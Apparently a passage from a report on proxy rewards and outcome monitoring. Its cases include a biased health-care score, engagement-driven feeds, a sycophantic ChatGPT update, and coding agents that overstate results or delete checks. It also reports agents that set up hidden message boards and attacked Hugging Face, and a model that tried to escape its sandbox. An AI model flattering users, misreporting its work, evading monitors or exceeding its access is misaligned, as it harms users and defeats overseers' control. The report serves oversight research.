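Privacy limits how far such audits can go. Xia and Miller could follow code for a year because the projects were public. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days protects its users but can't connect a conversation with what happened three months later. It could ask users for permission to follow their cases, but those who agree may be unlike other users. A company's own staff may also be unlike other users, since senior engineers, like those in the Qwen Team's data, will probably spot bad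 code that a beginner would accept.

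## What has outcome monitoring caught in deployed systems?

Companies and outside researchers have measured outcomes in some deployed systems and found large gaps between the proxy and the intended goal. The best-documented cases come from health care, social media, chat assistants and coding agents.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

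Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the largest of these tools. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. Its developers left race out of the data. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors had to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

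The hospital wanted to know who needed care, and cost was a proxy for need. To measure need separately from cost, Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at laboratory results and blood pressure.

At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

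Both findings can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. With the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost about $1,800 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

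To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

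| What the model predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were both ill and expensive to treat, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the selected group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

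Doctors had the final say over most admissions, and they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the places had gone to those predicted to have the most chronic conditions.

This case isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The tool used supervised learning, in which a model learns from past records to predict a known quantity. It took no actions, so it couldn't look for exploits, and a hack agent would have found nothing to report. The developers chose a poor target, and the model learned to predict it well. More data or a better algorithm would have improved the cost predictions without fixing the problem. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validity check of the tool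 would have approved cost as a measure. The failure appeared only when someone compared the scores with a measure of health.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop the label further for a future version. These results came from existing records, so they don't show how many more Black patients received help.

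In October 2019, New York's health commissioner and its financial regulator told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the tool, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes the company's reply that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." The reply was accurate, but hospitals were using the predictions to decide who needed care.

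Developers can compare candidate labels before they build a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one method, AEquity, on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that AEquity could identify the least biased label from the records of 1,024 patients.

### Social media feeds

Unlike the health-care tool, a recommender system affects the data it receives. If hostile posts get more replies, a system that rewards replies will show more of those posts, and people who want attention may write more of them.

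Platforms have changed their objectives several times in response to such problems. YouTube originally favoured videos that attracted clicks, which encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, measured in minutes. People can spend an hour on videos and feel that they wasted it, so YouTube later asked samples of viewers to rate what they had watched. It trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer and used the predictions in its recommendations, so the surveys, which had begun as a separate check on watch time, became part of the objective.

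Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". It measured these largely by comments, reactions and shares. An argument between strangers can produce dozens of comments, so the number of comments was a weak proxy for whether an interaction was meaningful. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents in which Facebook researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage and sensational posts. Facebook had by then cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, according to *The Washington Post*.

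Both companies have revised their systems many times since these changes. The evidence about the changes comes mostly from the companies' own accounts and from leaked documents, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one change from everything else happening on the platforms.

A randomised audit of Twitter provides better evidence, although it too describes an older system. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm with those in a newest-first feed. The algorithm's objective was engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. The researchers separately asked users which posts they wanted to see and how the posts made them feel. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose favourable results afterwards.

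The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards people's political opponents than the chronological feed did. Users said the hostile posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them. Their clicks and replies were therefore a poor guide to what they said they wanted, at least on politics.

As a possible fix, Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer posts from the other political side. Similarly, in the idealised recommender described earlier, raising some attributes lowered others. A platform that wanted both less hostility and more political variety would need to measure variety separately. The researchers proposed this ranking themselves, so the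 audit does not show how it would have worked as a permanent replacement for Twitter's algorithm.

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to estimate how rude, disrespectful or hostile posts affected both engagement and users' welfare. It explains that a platform might be slow to act on the results because most platforms earn their money from advertising. If toxic posts keep people on the site, removing them could reduce revenue.

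A 2026 experiment suggests that users may not mind the change. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a comparison of three feeds:

- one that showed the posts most likely to engage each user
- one that showed the newest posts first
- one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who posted extremely often, and more to posts likely to encourage constructive discussion

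The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months. Each week they asked participants about the tone of discussion, their feelings towards political opponents and their enjoyment of the platform. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts while preserving enjoyment.

This is encouraging, because a platform could improve one outcome without making its service less pleasant. But Facebook's two-year experiment with quality checks suggests that two months may be too short to be sure. A platform might also reject a feed that people like just as much but use less, because it could bring in less revenue.

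### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the objective had changed. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the model's information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Users sometimes give better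 ratings to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before release.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Results were generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy |

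OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the offline tests and the user trial than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed, because one of the measures OpenAI looks at in such trials is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating it had just added to the training reward. A model trained to earn good ratings can be expected to get them. The trial also considered usage patterns and direct comparisons between answers, but people who enjoy flattery might use a flattering model more and prefer its answers. The expert testers were the only people involved whose judgement did not depend on whether the model had pleased them as customers.

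The testers' warnings were vague, however, and a company would release very little if it held back every model whose tone a few testers disliked. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and a specific test for it could have confirmed or dispelled the testers' doubts.

The outcome became clear after OpenAI rolled the model out to the public over 24 and 25 April. Some users posted examples of absurd praise, and others found more dangerous behaviour. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

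By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the user trial went well. The company committed to acting on imperfect measurements and testers' judgements in such cases. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let some volunteers try new models early, and promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

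These rules address the decision that went wrong by giving testers' judgements formal weight when the numbers look good. Someone under pressure to release must still decide which doubts are serious enough to act on.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could improve the objective, as delayed feedback did for the shopping assistant studied by Liang and colleagues. But once OpenAI trains on long-term satisfaction, it will need another measure to check whether satisfied users are better off.

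### The reward that spread goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The cause was a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted this personality to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, but the reward favoured answers with creatures in them.

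The first signs came from outside the training process, after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

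OpenAI then compared different kinds of conversation and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other conversations. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

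OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins also rose without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples. The reward had made goblins more common in those answers, and later training taught the model to imitate them. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

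OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, telling the model to avoid the subject. The instruction suppressed the behavior in one model without removing its cause, which the changes to the reward and data addressed for later models.

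The mentions of goblins did little harm, but the case shows that a reward for one setting can change behaviour in others. It also shows the value of breaking an overall figure into smaller groups, since OpenAI found the cause after seeing that the mentions were concentrated in one personality. Counting a rare word is easy, but if the reward had made the model slightly more confident when it was wrong, OpenAI would have had to check millions of answers for accuracy to see the same pattern.

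### Coding agents that claim too much

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study of real coding sessions, examined two ways coding agents can seem more successful than they are. Overselling means giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening tests, reviews or other checks without the user's permission.

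Rewards for passing tests or pleasing users do not directly measure whether an agent reports its work honestly. Transluce's researchers therefore compared what agents told users with the commands, errors and test results in the session record. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and from Transluce's own work. Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most of the SWE-chat sessions.

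A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a detailed rubric. To check for overselling, it collected the agent's claims and looked for evidence of each one. If an agent said the tests had passed, for example, the judge checked whether the agent had run them. The judge accepted honest statements of doubt as long as they identified the specific thing the agent had not checked. A misleading claim counted against the agent even if the agent corrected it later.

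The judge also marked some cases as severe because the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, before deciding whether to overturn the judgement.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe cases | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe cases |
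|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Many of the ordinary cases were minor. One agent listed a link on a web page under "Verified working", although it could not see the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link and successfully deployed the code, so the claim was probably true, and the user could check it at a glance.

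In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a software plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented a decision for each, saved them as the user's choices and presented a summary. The user found out only because they could not remember answering any questions.

In another session, the user's setup let an agent coordinate other agents but not write code itself. When an automatic check blocked it from making changes, the agent deleted the check's trigger. In their written reasoning, agents often called such steps pragmatic, especially when they thought a change was small. Written project rules did not reliably prevent such behavior.

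These rates are useful evidence that the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, where nobody set up a situation to tempt the agent, but they are a poor estimate of how often it occurs in general. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, almost half of the total. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1% instead of 1.9%. That user had unusually explicit rules about code review, so agents had more rules to break. In many other sessions, the user had set up no checks, so monitor evasion was impossible.

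The large difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions could come from the users, the projects or the way people gave instructions. Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because people used different models for different work. Transluce recommends replaying the same tasks with several agents to compare them fairly.

The study also covers only the sessions themselves, so it can show that an agent falsely claimed to have run tests, but not whether the code later failed. Combining its records with follow-up like Xia and Miller's would show how much the false claims harmed users.

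Transluce does not train the agents it studied, so fixing the problem is up to their developers. They could reward agents for accurate reports as well as for passing tests, and could turn some of the severe sessions into training tasks or tests. Transluce published its rubrics and data, so others could repeat the measurement on newer models.

### What monitoring missed or caught late

Some of these failures took much longer to discover than others. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem three days after the release began, but took several months to connect the goblins with the Nerdy reward. The study that exposed the flaw in the health-care score used hospital records from 2013 to 2015 and was not published until 2019.

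The health-care score did far more harm than the goblins, so severity does not explain the difference. Anyone could recognise excessive praise in a single conversation and post it online. A patient who did not get a place in the care programme would probably never have known about the score, and no single patient could have seen that it favoured one group over another. To find that out, someone had to think of comparing thousands of patients.

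Access to data also mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues had what they describe as unusual access to the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, together with patients' later health. Companies rarely give outsiders this much information. A researcher with only the risk scores could not have compared them with illness, and one with only the costs might have concluded that the tool was fair.

Some failures are difficult to find even in a complete record. Transluce found it harder to detect an agent that left out something important than one that made a false statement, because the judge had to search the whole session to establish that an action was missing. The study therefore did not try to measure laziness. Users' reactions were sometimes unreliable too. Some users withdrew complaints, and others kept working with an agent that had repeatedly bypassed a check, perhaps because they found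 it convenient.

Publicly known cases are also a biased sample of all failures. Most became known because users noticed something strange, researchers obtained unusual data or a company published an explanation. Companies sometimes have little choice but to explain. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that people saw the instruction against goblins in Codex's published code before OpenAI explained it. A company that finds a similar problem in private can fix it without telling anyone.

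The public record omits failures that nobody detects, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is, and failures that companies catch early and repair quietly, which makes it look less effective. Known cases tend to involve outcomes that are easy to recognise, such as flattery and strange words, so they probably under-represent slow harms and harms to people who don't use the system.

For these reasons, the cases cannot show what share of deployed systems have serious gaps between proxy and goal, or how many of those gaps monitoring finds. To estimate either figure, companies would have to choose systems to check before anyone complained about them, and publish the results whether or not they found a problem. Transluce did part of this by reporting on its own sessions, where severe misconduct was very rare, as well as the public ones.

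## How do the three responses work as one process?

Outcome monitoring can show that a system is failing people without showing how the system earns its reward. An adversarial tester can find out how by trying to earn the same reward dishonestly, and engineers can then change what they reward. The new reward will have gaps too, so the engineers need to check it against new outcomes.

### A support assistant in three rounds

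This example and its figures are invented. A broadband provider uses an AI assistant to answer 10,000 support requests a month, and it wants customers' connections to work and keep working. A month after the requests, staff phone 400 randomly chosen customers and ask whether the problem is gone. Chance can move the result of a sample this size by about 5 percentage points either way. The company never uses the calls to train the assistant.

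| Round | What earns the reward | Requests that earned it | Solved after a month, according to the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nothing yet | – | 58% |
| 1 | Closing the ticket | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | A customer rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | No further contact about the problem for 30 days | 90% | 70% |

In the first round, the assistant learns to close almost every ticket, but the calls show that it solves fewer problems than before. Engineers read a sample of conversations and see only long, accurate instructions. They then tell a second model to close tickets without solving anything. It finds that the system closes a ticket when the customer has been silent for ten minutes, which is less time than it takes to follow long instructions. The engineers could extend the time limit, but a closed ticket would still be weak evidence that the connection works, so they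 switch to ratings.

Before the second round, the hack agent practises on simulated customers. It gets high ratings by promising refunds it has no authority to give, and the engineers block this. It misses another exploit, telling customers that a repair will take effect overnight, because each simulated customer disappears after rating the conversation, so the fault can't return. The calls expose the problem, since 100 of the 400 customers had heard the overnight promise and only 35 of them had a working connection, compared with 213 of the other 300.

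The company then rewards the assistant when a customer does not get in touch again, by any channel, for 30 days. It had been tracking repeat contacts as an outcome, but now that they determine the reward, the calls are its main independent check. This time the hack agent finds an exploit that the calls would not have revealed. Switching off a router's firewall permanently fixes certain faults but exposes the customer to attackers, and the customer would still tell a caller that the problem was solved. The engineers forbid the change and add an automatic check of the router's settings.

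Another exploit gets past every check. When a fault is hard to fix, the assistant encourages the customer to switch providers. Customers who leave never contact support again, so the assistant earns its reward. The engineers did not anticipate this when they wrote the rule, the simulated customers cannot cancel, and staff call only current customers. If 400 of the 10,000 customers left with their problems unsolved, including them in the calls would lower the result from 70% to about 67%, too small a change for 400 calls to detect reliably.

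The company finds out only when its finance department asks why cancellations have risen. It can then count a cancellation as a failure, phone former customers too, and let the simulated customers cancel.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI was already repairing faulty training tasks, testing its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring its network when its models attacked Hugging Face. Several warnings came before the attack, but none led the company to stop the models in time.

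The trouble began during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, agents received some tasks in May without the files or internet access they needed. Some agents left notes for one another in a shared software repository, using it as an unauthorised message board. Training also rewarded some agents for working around the limits of their environments. OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

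| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Runs continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | The repository crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Revoked the agents' access, fixed known weaknesses, rebuilt the repository and restarted cybersecurity evaluations |
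| 19–25 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation, then all training and use of the model |

The agents had set up a new message board by 8 July, one day after the evaluations restarted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that turned to cheating usually had impossible tasks. They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

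The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Accounts differ on what continued after the repairs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training, and Rogero also says that training continued. OpenAI's technical report states that cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Evaluations do not normally strengthen behaviour as training does, but these agents came from a model that had already learned to look for ways around its restrictions. Rogero dates OpenAI's discovery to the July crash, but OpenAI now says that one of its teams saw warning signs in late May.

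OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. This does not explain why the May observation went no further, or why the 27 June finding had not reached those leaders a week later. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its process. METR did not investigate the company's safeguards or response, so its findings cannot confirm or correct this part of the account.

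### Who can stop a run or block a release?

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June evaluation continued because nobody decided that it had to stop, but under the new rule responders should pause a run if they are still unsure. This suits severe alerts, but pausing for every minor warning would interrupt too much of a company's work.

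People can also dismiss warnings too easily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. A second reviewer could examine a random sample of dismissed warnings to estimate how many were correct.

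Releases need a similar rule. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI allowed concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the numbers looked good. At the broadband company, a manager whose bonus depends on closed tickets should not have the final say on a release. The company could decide in advance that if the call results fall by more than 5 points, it will delay the release until someone has found the cause.

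### How fast can training run?

Anthropic found that by spring 2026 it was building training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploits, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated them only after repairs.

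A team that builds 300 environments a week and can review only 200 will have a backlog of 1,000 after ten weeks. It can build fewer or review more, but if it trains on the unreviewed environments, the model may learn to exploit them before anyone has reviewed them.

Slow outcomes also limit the pace of changes. The broadband company could make small corrections weekly, but change the reward only when it has the month's call results.

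Faster monitoring takes substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But the company also describes great cost and delay from the security work that followed the incident.

### Which evidence stays out of training?

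The broadband company could turn repeat contacts into a reward because it still had the calls. If it later wants to train on the calls too, it should first collect another measure alongside them for several months to learn what normal results look like.

Deciding to keep evidence out of training is not enough if the training software can still use it. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide their thinking. But it found that a fraction of runs had done so by accident because of incorrect settings, and its April overhaul added technical safeguards. The broadband company could likewise store the call results where its training software cannot read them.

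Anthropic also designed its new monitor for reinforcement learning so that models would have less incentive to evade it.

### When is a patch not enough?

Fixing an environment is usually enough if the model has not yet learned the exploit. Otherwise, developers may also have to return to an earlier version of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that had not learned these habits.

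Going back three days is possible only if someone notices the behaviour within days. At OpenAI, the behaviour had been developing for about two months by the July repairs, and the company did not yet understand it. When the message board returned after the repairs, that was a strong reason to stop, because it showed that the agents could replace a route once OpenAI closed it. Possible harm to outsiders is a reason to stop even sooner.

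Both companies later paused some training, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's own post, the pause lasted several weeks and covered "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or a better monitor.

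Anthropic also tested what could happen without such precautions. It trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave as much. A normal mixture of environments would probably have a weaker effect, since all 80 of these were faulty, but the result is a good reason to pause training and repair environments.

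### A right of appeal

Many of the agents at OpenAI had no honest way to succeed. One proposed remedy is a right of appeal, which would let a system pause a task and report that the task is impossible or ambiguous, or that the grader is wrong. The system would have to attach evidence that a separate judge can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or ask the exact question it needs answered to continue. It would also state the probability that its appeal will succeed.

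An automated judge that takes little compute handles the obvious cases and passes uncertain ones to more capable judges, and the final judge is a person. If the judge accepts an appeal that the task was impossible, the developers reset the attempt. Otherwise, the ordinary reward stands.

The appeal gets its own score for calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the results. One suitable measure is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a failed one. Suppose an appeal has a 20% chance of success. If the system states 20%, its average penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If it exaggerates and states 90%, its average penalty rises to 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65.

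This scoring discourages a system from exaggerating an appeal's chances, but not from filing weak appeals. A system could appeal every difficult task, honestly give each appeal a 2% chance, and receive an average penalty of only 0.02 while giving the judges more appeals than they can handle. Developers could refuse to hear appeals given less than a 50% chance, but a system with a 40% chance might then claim 50%. Its average penalty would rise only from 0.24 to 0.25, and it would gain a 40% chance of having the failure overturned. A fixed penalty for each rejected appeal would be better, because it would discourage weak appeals without rewarding a false probability.

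But that penalty would give the system more reason to stay silent, and a system that never appeals already avoids the calibration penalty. The proposal therefore has developers ask the system at random points how likely an appeal would be to succeed, and penalise it if it gives a high probability but has not appealed. They also plant tasks they know to be impossible and penalise the system for staying silent on them. A system might learn to recognise the planted tasks, so developers have to keep asking the random questions on ordinary tasks too.

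A more serious weakness is that a successful exploit still earns the full reward, while a successful appeal only cancels the attempt. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would increase the reward for honesty, but could also encourage false reports unless someone checks them.

Appeals would work best where the evidence is simple. In May, a judge could quickly have confirmed that a file was missing. The 198 unsolved tasks would have been much harder to judge, because repeated failure does not prove that a task is impossible. Developers could mark attempts at such tasks as unresolved and leave them out of training. The proposal is speculative, and the simpler option of letting models give up has had mixed results.

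### Legal duties after release

The EU AI Act will make some monitoring compulsory. Providers of high-risk systems must have a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

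A broadband support assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The rules may also miss dangerous systems that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.
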